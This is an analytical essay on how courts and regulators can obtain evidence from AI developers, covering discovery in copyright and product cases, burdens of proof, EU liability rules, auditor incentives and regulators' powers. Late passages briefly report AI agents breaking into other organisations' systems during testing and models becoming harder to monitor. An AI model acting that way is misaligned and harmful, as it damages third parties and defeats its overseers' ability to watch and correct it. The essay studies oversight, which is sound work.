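Before the dispute over the logs, the publishers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used for training. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November they said that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines.

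Despite these problems, the publishers can now support their accusation of copying with an estimate that the court can examine. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers' experts estimate OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in dispute. The publishers seek a ruling without trial on a Times article only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the training data and the two texts share a run of 16 words. OpenAI can dispute that threshold.

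OpenAI's witness on regurgitation, an engineer, Vinnie Monaco, gave his first deposition in January 2026. Wang reviewed the video and found Monaco unprepared. He had spent two to five hours preparing for three topics and had spoken only to lawyers. He could name only four of the many people who had worked on Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang concluded that the objections and evasive answers had obstructed the questioning, and Monaco had to testify again.

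The publishers say Monaco admitted at his second deposition in April that OpenAI had been able to search its data and logs for their articles all along, and had done so even before the first publisher sued. Most of the testimony they quote is redacted. If they are right, the court spent more than a year designing inspections and samples around a false statement about what OpenAI could do. Neither the judge nor the publishers could easily have checked that statement, because it described OpenAI's internal tools.

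The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that proper evidence would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI denies obstructing them. It says they want to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The finding the publishers want would punish the loss of evidence, but it could also make the verdict less accurate if regurgitation is as rare as both sides' experts found.

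In September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the essential facts are undisputed. With the sanctions motion still pending, the publishers pressed their claims about ChatGPT's answers only against Microsoft. OpenAI filed its opposition to the publishers' motion on 23 October (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

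### Where the training books came from

Discovery has been especially good at showing where developers got their books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over Books3, a known collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Discovery revealed much larger sources. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and at least two million from another pirate collection. It later bought millions of printed books and scanned them.

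These facts decided much of the case. Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors also began with Books3, which Meta had named in a research paper. In discovery, they learned that Meta had considered paying publishers for licences, then downloaded books from LibGen and other pirate libraries after the question reached its chief executive. Yet Meta won summary judgment on training two days after Alsup's ruling. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that AI models might harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, but these authors had offered almost no evidence of it. He stressed that his decision did not make Meta's conduct lawful. Discovery had given the authors important information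 about Meta's sources, but the deciding issue was market harm, and they needed economists to address that.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two training collections as "Books1" and "Books2", names that didn't reveal where the books came from. According to Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by authors suing OpenAI, employees had called the collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", and the company changed the names to hide their origin. The public version of the filing redacts the number of books OpenAI downloaded.

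### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The coordinated product-liability cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve of them as JCCP 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide because OpenAI had designed it to please users and released it without enough testing.

Austin (2026) says in *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* that the plaintiffs will probably seek internal safety evaluations, records of attempts to provoke harmful answers, messages about product plans, and documents on known risks. These would show what the company knew, which a user's own chats cannot show.

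Copyright lawyers can search logs for matching text, but no similar search will find a harmful pattern of flattery. If a developer handed over 20 million conversations in a case about flattery, the gap in expertise between it and the plaintiffs would therefore remain larger than in the Times's copyright case.

AI developers can also use discovery to demand information from the people suing them. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, for a list of the people who attended his memorial. Requests like this may discourage grieving families from suing. Judges can narrow such requests, as one did when the image-generation company Midjourney sought information about film studios' own use of AI (Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*).

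### Three older searches

Older software disputes are better evidence of whether an opposing party finds what others missed, because someone else had already examined the system in each one.

The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran it, and courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her expert, Charles McLachlan, asked for records of the system's faults but got few. He could suggest how Horizon might have gone wrong, but English law presumed that computers work, and the jury convicted her. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported defects that had affected 76 branches but said it had so far found no evidence of a system-wide problem. The firm later complained that the Post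 Office had withheld files.

About 550 subpostmasters then brought a civil suit, *Bates v Post Office*. Their expert, Jason Coyne, obtained Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a record of faults and how staff should deal with them, and a much larger set of incident reports. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log. After reading these records, Coyne and the Post Office's expert agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. In December 2019 the judge ruled that the original Horizon had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021.

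New York State's forensic science commission approved the DNA program FST in 2010, based on validation studies that tested its answers on samples of known origin. In 2016, a federal court ordered disclosure of the source code to Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defendant Kevin Johnson. Adams read the code and found that FST left out some stretches of DNA without reporting the omission. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence, so the court never decided whether the omission had mattered in Johnson's case.

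The Toyota dispute ended less clearly. After drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. NASA's engineers investigated for about ten months and had access to more than 280,000 lines of source code for the 2005 Camry. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the large, dangerous accelerations, but that this did not mean such a fault could not occur.

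Michael Barr, an expert for people suing Toyota, studied Toyota's code in a guarded room for more than 18 months. He testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry, that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle and disable several safety checks with it. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed that the main chip's memory could correct such errors. The jury found Toyota liable, although nobody could confirm that such a failure had caused the crash, because it would have left no trace in the wreck.

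Of the three cases, Horizon is the strongest evidence that discovery can produce accurate findings, because experts on both sides agreed about the bugs and an appeals court later overturned convictions. FST shows that reading code can reveal a fact that testing missed. In Toyota's case, two capable groups read much of the same code and reached different conclusions. The jurors could not read the code themselves, so their verdict is weak evidence of which group was right.

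### Searches that found little

People remember these disputes because someone found a flaw. Suppose experts inspect 200 programs on behalf of the developers' opponents and find serious hidden flaws in ten. If only those ten cases become famous, anyone judging by the well-known inspections will conclude that experts always find a serious flaw, when they actually find one in 5% of programs.

Discovery sometimes produces less dramatic findings. When defendants in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a machine that measures alcohol on drivers' breath, experts for both sides examined its source code. They found errors, including one that could distort the result when a driver gave a third sample. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court ordered corrections but held that the machine was reliable enough to use. Similarly, the publishers' experts searched for regurgitation and found some,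 but it was rare.

The three famous cases show that approval and earlier inspection can miss serious flaws. They can't show how often this happens, or that the later experts found the flaws because of hostile motives. Those experts also had more to work with. Coyne had the error log that McLachlan lacked, Adams had code where the commission had test results, and Barr had more time than NASA and better information about the chip. A neutral expert with the same access might have found the same flaws. But a party who stands to lose the case is more likely to keep demanding that access.

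### Cost, secrecy and delay

The subpostmasters settled for £57.75 million, but legal costs and payments to the case's investors left them with about £12 million, or about £22,000 each. Most people harmed by an AI system could not begin such a case alone. In the Times's suit, where both sides are rich, the publishers count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings on this one set of disputes. Coordinated cases such as JCCP 5431 help because many families can share one search. Judges can also make an obstructive company pay, but those payments come late, and a plaintiff who runs out of money first will never receive them.

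A developer can also bury useful evidence in a huge disclosure. The word "Giraffe" first reached the publishers in June 2024, as one entry in a list of proposed search terms attached to an email. They didn't write to OpenAI about specific Giraffe datasets until eight months later. A plaintiff needs her own expert at this stage, long before trial, to recognise that an odd project name may matter. Courts usually appoint their own experts too late to do this, and those experts do not work for her.

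Protective orders can keep the findings from everyone outside the case. Adams could not discuss FST's code publicly until the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the court to release it in 2017, although laboratories had used the program in many other prosecutions. Barr's full report on Toyota remains sealed. Yet without secrecy, developers would fight inspection even harder, and users' chats and working source code deserve some protection. Judges could release conclusions about safety while keeping the code and chats sealed. Settlements can also end a case early, as in *Bookout*, where the parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. But a settlement does not always keep the facts from the public, since Alsup had described Anthropic's downloads in a public ruling before the company agreed to pay.

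Discovery usually begins only after someone has suffered harm and sued, but the prospect of it may change behaviour earlier. Austin quotes the lawyer Harshita Ganesh, who expects companies with well-documented, repeated safety tests to be in a much better position in court. But a manager who fears that plaintiffs will read a memo about a risk may not write it, or may send it to a lawyer and claim privilege. In the lawsuit that authors brought against OpenAI, the parties have fought over messages between the company and its lawyers about deleting pirated data. Stein said these might be privileged but that OpenAI's changing position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

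### Can AI read the documents?

If a developer hands over a million documents, a reviewer who reads 50 an hour would need 20,000 hours, which only a large law firm could supply. Software that learns from a lawyer's decisions on a few documents can sort the rest. In a 2011 study, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared two such systems with human reviewers on requests for documents from the failed energy company Enron. The systems found 77% of the relevant documents on average, against 59% for the reviewers, and people had to read only about 2% of the collection. Cormack's team had built one of the systems, which is a reason for some caution. Unlike those systems, today's language models can also summarise documents and answer questions about them.

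If lawyers read only 2% of the documents, the work falls from 20,000 hours to about 400, which a small firm could manage. This helps the poorer side more, because the developer could already afford to read everything. But a system that finds 77% of relevant documents could still miss the one memo that would decide the case. The plaintiff's lawyers should also check a random sample of the documents the system rejects, though the sample could easily miss a single memo too.

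Using AI to review documents raises new disputes. Austin reports a May 2026 ruling that one side could demand the prompts an expert had used to select documents. Such demands let the opponent check for biased searches, but they also add cost. A protective order may forbid sending confidential files to an outside AI service. A plaintiff suing a developer may also not want to rely on that developer's model to find the evidence.

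Cheaper document review helps only with documents the developer has handed over. It cannot restore a deleted log, run a retired model, or make a witness prepare. Developers can also use AI in discovery, and no team of lawyers could have made OpenAI's redactions by hand.

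## Who should bear the doubt when the judge still cannot tell?

Even after discovery and expert testimony, the judge in the chatbot suit may not know whether the update caused the harm. She still has to rule for someone, and the burden of proof determines who loses. In most civil cases the plaintiff bears it, so gaps in the evidence help the developer, even if the developer could have filled them. Moving some of the burden to the developer makes more of those gaps count against the party best able to fill them.

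### How sure does the judge need to be?

The burden of proof settles who has to persuade the judge, and the standard of proof settles how sure she has to be. The right standard depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the developer is at fault, F the cost of wrongly finding fault, and M the cost of wrongly clearing a developer that is at fault. Ruling against the developer has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and clearing it has an expected cost of pM. Ruling against it is the cheaper choice when

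(1 − p)F < pM, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

Suppose the claim is for €1 million. A wrong ruling costs either the developer or the victim that amount, so F and M are equal and the threshold is 50%. This is the ordinary civil standard in England and the United States, where the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay a new model. A needless delay would cost €20 million, and releasing a dangerous model would cost €180 million. The regulator should delay the release if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. If it thinks that chance is 30%, it should delay even though the model is probably safe. A court using the 50% threshold would rule for the developer on the same evidence.

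The formula takes the evidence as given. But the choice of who bears the burden also affects how much evidence the parties produce.

### Making silence expensive

A presumption is a rule that a court must treat something as true unless the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose no presumption applies, and a developer facing a €1 million claim has test results that would show whether its product was defective. Disclosing them would cost €50,000 in staff time and lost secrecy. If the plaintiff cannot prove a defect without the results, the developer wins by withholding them. Even a developer with a sound product will withhold them to save the €50,000.

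If the court instead presumes a defect whenever the developer withholds the results, a developer with a sound product will spend €50,000 to avoid losing €1 million. One with a defective product gains nothing by disclosing, so it stays silent and loses, and the court decides both cases correctly. Unravelling also depends on inferring a defect from silence, but it works only if the judge is suspicious enough to make that inference herself, whereas a presumption requires her to make it.

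The rule works less well for small claims. If only €20,000 is at stake, a developer with a sound product would rather lose than spend €50,000 on disclosure. A presumption can also lead to the right verdict without revealing the facts. For example, a developer with a memo that would support a hundred similar claims may prefer to lose one case and keep the memo hidden.

### The European Union's new rules

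Presumptions of this kind apply to new AI products in the European Union from 9 December 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

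Under Article 9, a claimant who brought the chatbot suit in a European court would first have to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The developer would then have to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and the developer can ask the claimant for evidence too, such as her chat history.

The court can also order the developer to present its evidence in an easily understood form. According to the directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, this evidence can include new documents that the developer must compile from its records. A list of every evaluation of the update would help the claimant more than a million unsorted files, although her expert would need to check that the list was complete. Article 9 does not mention a right to run tests on the model, so the access gap may remain.

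Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the power to demand understandable evidence a significant change for countries that have traditionally had little discovery. It also notes that in many member states, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged. A manager there could not keep a memo about a risk out of court just by sending it to an in-house lawyer.

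Article 10 sets out the presumptions.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer did not disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
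| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption is probably the most important for AI, because it addresses the expertise gap that can remain after disclosure. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the model works. The preamble names machine learning as a technology that can make a case complex enough to qualify.

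She then has to show only that the defect or causal link is "likely", whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. By the formula above, a 90% standard makes sense only if wrongly finding fault is nine times as bad as wrongly clearing the developer. The directive does not give a percentage for "likely". If courts take it to mean just over 50%, they will treat the two mistakes as about equally bad.

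### Which products and which countries?

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the previous rules still apply to older ones. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not. Under the preamble, a substantial update counts as a new product, so a chatbot released years ago could still come under the directive.

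The preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, and an injured user could reply that the advice came from defective software. The directive does not clearly settle who is right.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss of private data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed under it for the July attack. Nor could someone whose only complaint was that an AI system had discriminated against them.

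A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer that was honestly overconfident cannot use this defence if other researchers already knew how to find the flaw. Member states may limit or drop the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

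All 27 member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, but many were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany then published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had a draft, but by 4 December its government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

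If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. But a claimant cannot rely on the directive against a private company, so she may not benefit from the new presumptions. The national versions may also differ. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

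### The law that the Commission withdrew

A second directive would have covered some of the cases that this one leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, whether brought by individuals or businesses. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causality. If a claimant proved that a developer had breached a relevant duty, for example, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output.

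The European Commission concluded that no agreement on its proposed AI liability directive was in sight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. It approved the withdrawal of the proposal in July 2025 and published it that October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

The attacks by AI agents during testing revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive may not cover those stages, because a model still in testing may not count as on the market or in service. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish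 centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules. That Act lets regulators fine a developer, but a fine does not compensate the people the developer harmed.

### Do presumptions make innocent developers pay?

Critics of presumptions worry that developers will pay for harm they did not cause, or settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them. If a developer needed €80,000 of expert work to rebut a presumption and could not recover the money, it would lose less by settling for €50,000, even if it was certain to win. In many European countries the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal costs, which makes such settlements less attractive. But the developer cannot recover its costs from a claimant who has no money.

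Defenders reply that every presumption in Article 10 is rebuttable. The developer can show that the product was safe, that something else caused the harm, or that proof was not excessively difficult for the claimant. This is a good answer when the developer is hiding relevant evidence, but a much weaker one when nobody can explain why the model behaved as it did, because the developer then cannot rebut the presumption either.

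In those cases, the presumption improves accuracy only if most of the claims that trigger it are sound. Suppose 100 claimants persuade courts that a defect is likely, and neither side can prove anything more. If 60 of the products were defective, presuming a defect produces 40 wrong verdicts, and not presuming one produces 60. If only 30 were defective, the presumption produces 70 wrong verdicts instead of 30. Whether it improves accuracy therefore depends on how well judges can recognise a likely defect, which is hard to measure when nobody finds out which products were defective.

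Nobody has measured how the new presumptions affect verdicts or settlements, because the directive does not apply to older products. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, predicts that the directive will increase the number of claims. The additional claims could be weak ones, sound ones that people previously could not afford to bring, or both. For now, the case for the presumptions rests on reasoning about incentives and on laboratory experiments in which penalties made people lie less.

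### When the law presumes that the computer works

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours whoever relies on the computer. From the mid-1980s, an Act of Parliament required a party using computer records in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued that it served no useful purpose, and courts have applied the presumption since.

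This presumption is rebuttable too, but that did not help the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of the system's faults. The chance to rebut a presumption helps only a party who can get the evidence. The European rules require rebuttal from the manufacturer, which usually has the records, while the English rule can require it from a defendant who has never seen them.

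Horizon shows how much harm the presumption can do, but not how often it leads to a wrong verdict. Most computer records in criminal trials are probably accurate, and making prosecutors prove that a phone was working before using its text messages would waste a lot of time. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall, who later represented some of the subpostmasters, and several computer scientists proposed a compromise. A party relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, and would have to prove it reliable only if the disclosure gave reason for doubt.

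The Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on reforming the rule in January 2025, and closed that consultation in April.

### When the evidence is gone

A court cannot order a developer to disclose logs that no longer exist. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge can do when a party loses electronic evidence. It applies if the party did not take reasonable steps to keep evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting that side tell the jury about the loss. The judge must find that the party meant to keep the evidence from its opponent before presuming that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, telling jurors that they may or must presume this, or deciding the whole case against that party.

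Requiring intent makes sense if developers who lose logs by accident are as likely to lose ones that would help their case as ones that would hurt it. A court then cannot infer from the loss what the logs contained, and assuming the worst would make verdicts less accurate. But proving intent requires evidence of what the developer's staff were thinking, and the developer holds most of that evidence too. A merely careless developer faces a milder penalty, even though the plaintiff has lost just as much.

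Judges can also treat the same conduct differently. Google let employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting. In a suit by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chats out of court, and in 2023 he told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. In the government's search case, Judge Mehta criticised the practice in 2024 but imposed no sanction. Google lost both cases, so it is hard to tell whether the inference made any difference.

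### Penalties for misleading a regulator

Recent AI laws also penalise false statements made outside court. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects some honest overconfidence. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

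The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A developer of general-purpose models that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office has had the power to impose such fines since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, explains to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

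The size of the penalty matters because regulators will not catch every lie. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would gain $50 million from a false statement and has a 10% chance of being caught. A $1 million penalty has an expected cost of only $100,000, so lying is profitable. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, and its expected cost of $60 million is more than the developer would gain. Penalties of just $1 worked well in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, but they applied to every lie.

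The AI Act penalises incomplete answers, so it also covers selective disclosure, at least when the AI Office has asked for the information and notices that some of it is missing.

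## How can a regulator check a firm that knows more than it does?

Regulators of factories, banks and aircraft have tried for decades to notice what firms leave out of their answers. Unlike courts, they can act before anyone gets hurt and can return every year. But few have enough staff to check everything, so most depend on work done by the firm or by people it pays.

| Tool | Gap it addresses | Main weakness |
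|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Information | The firm judges what it has to report |
| Power to demand documents | Information | The regulator must know what to ask for |
| The regulator's own tests | Access | They need skilled staff, computing power and the model |
| Regulator's staff inside the firm | Information and access | They may start to think like the firm |
| Third-party auditors | Expertise and access | They may want to please whoever hires them |
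| Delegated certification | Expertise | Employees judge their own employer's product |
| Protected whistleblowers | Information | They can reveal only what some insider knows |

Whistleblowers can tell a regulator things it would not have thought to ask about. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, outside auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The study covered only frauds that came to light, so it does not show how often insiders kept quiet.

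### Who pays the auditor?

The strongest evidence on third-party audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years.

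About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number the plant needed. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

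The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. The experiment is unusual among studies of oversight because it measured both whether the reports were true and whether the firms behaved better.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new one, so a difference in skill or honesty between two groups of auditors cannot explain the result. But Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed who assigned, paid and checked the auditors, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

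The changes should work better together. Suppose an auditor keeps a plant's business, worth $700 a year, by reporting a false pass, and engineers re-check one reading in five. The penalty for a false pass would have to exceed $3,500 to make honest reporting more profitable. If a random draw decides who audits the plant next year, the auditor no longer gains any business from a false pass, so a much smaller penalty is enough unless the plant offers a bribe.

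Extra inspections can do little good when they are chosen at random. In a related Gujarat experiment published in 2018, the same four economists had the regulator's staff inspect some plants twice as often, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The staff were already good at picking out the worst polluters, and the random visits found fewer extreme violations than those the staff chose. An AI regulator with a small staff may similarly gain more from a good tip about where to look than from a second round of routine tests.

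OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This arrangement is much like Gujarat's old one. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors will have so few potential clients that losing one would mean losing a large part of the market.

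Gujarat's auditors reported false passes even though they needed the state's approval to work. This weakens one defence that could be made of the arrangement, that a safety auditor needs a reputation for honesty and would lose it after a disaster. AI audits may be harder to re-check than pollution readings, because two AI auditors may disagree about which tests matter, while a second engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney. Random re-checks would work best for the parts of an audit that another team can repeat, such as a score on a fixed set of prompts.

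### When the regulator uses the firm's own expertise

Regulators sometimes let the firm do the assessment itself, because its staff understand the product best. Bank regulators did this with credit risk. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and those estimates helped determine how much capital the banks needed.

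Underestimating risk is profitable for a bank when its capital requirement depends on its own model. Under the international formula for corporate loans, with its standard assumptions, a bank lending €100 million to borrowers with a 2% chance of default needs about €9.2 million in capital. If its model puts the chance at 1%, it needs about €7.4 million.

Germany phased the models in, so researchers could compare loans under the new approach with loans under the old one. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in *The limits of model-based regulation* that the banks' estimates of default rates were on average 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. For loans with a true default rate of 2%, that would understate the risk by a quarter to a half. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often than the others, even though their estimated default rates were lower.

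Banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Behn and colleagues add that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it. Honest modelling errors would not follow the banks' incentives so closely. The regulator could compare estimates with defaults only years later, after the banks had benefited from holding less capital.

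AI developers' estimates of risk may be even harder to check afterwards. Most of the dangers developers assess have never happened, so there may be nothing like a loan default rate to show that an estimate was too optimistic.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers such as Boeing appoint their own employees to check designs on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing, who remained on the company's payroll.

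Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated wrongly. Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session.

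The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the Boeing 737 Max crashes to faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew important facts and did not pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

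The 737 MAX case shows that adding experts did little for the FAA when those experts did not tell it what they knew. It does not show that delegation usually fails, since commercial flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work. Democratic committee staff wrote the House report, and an expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department had earlier called the certification system effective.

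### What governments can see of AI

The EU's AI Office has the broadest formal powers. When a developer's documents are not enough, the AI Act lets the Office require access to the model, through a query interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Because the Office picks the experts, a developer cannot replace one who finds too many problems. The Office can also take the model off the market.

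Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing. These would have been useful in July. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

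The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

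By 6 December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

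In an open letter, several nonprofits, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

American states see less of what developers do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers but does not reward them. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours and create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law gives the state a routine right to test models.

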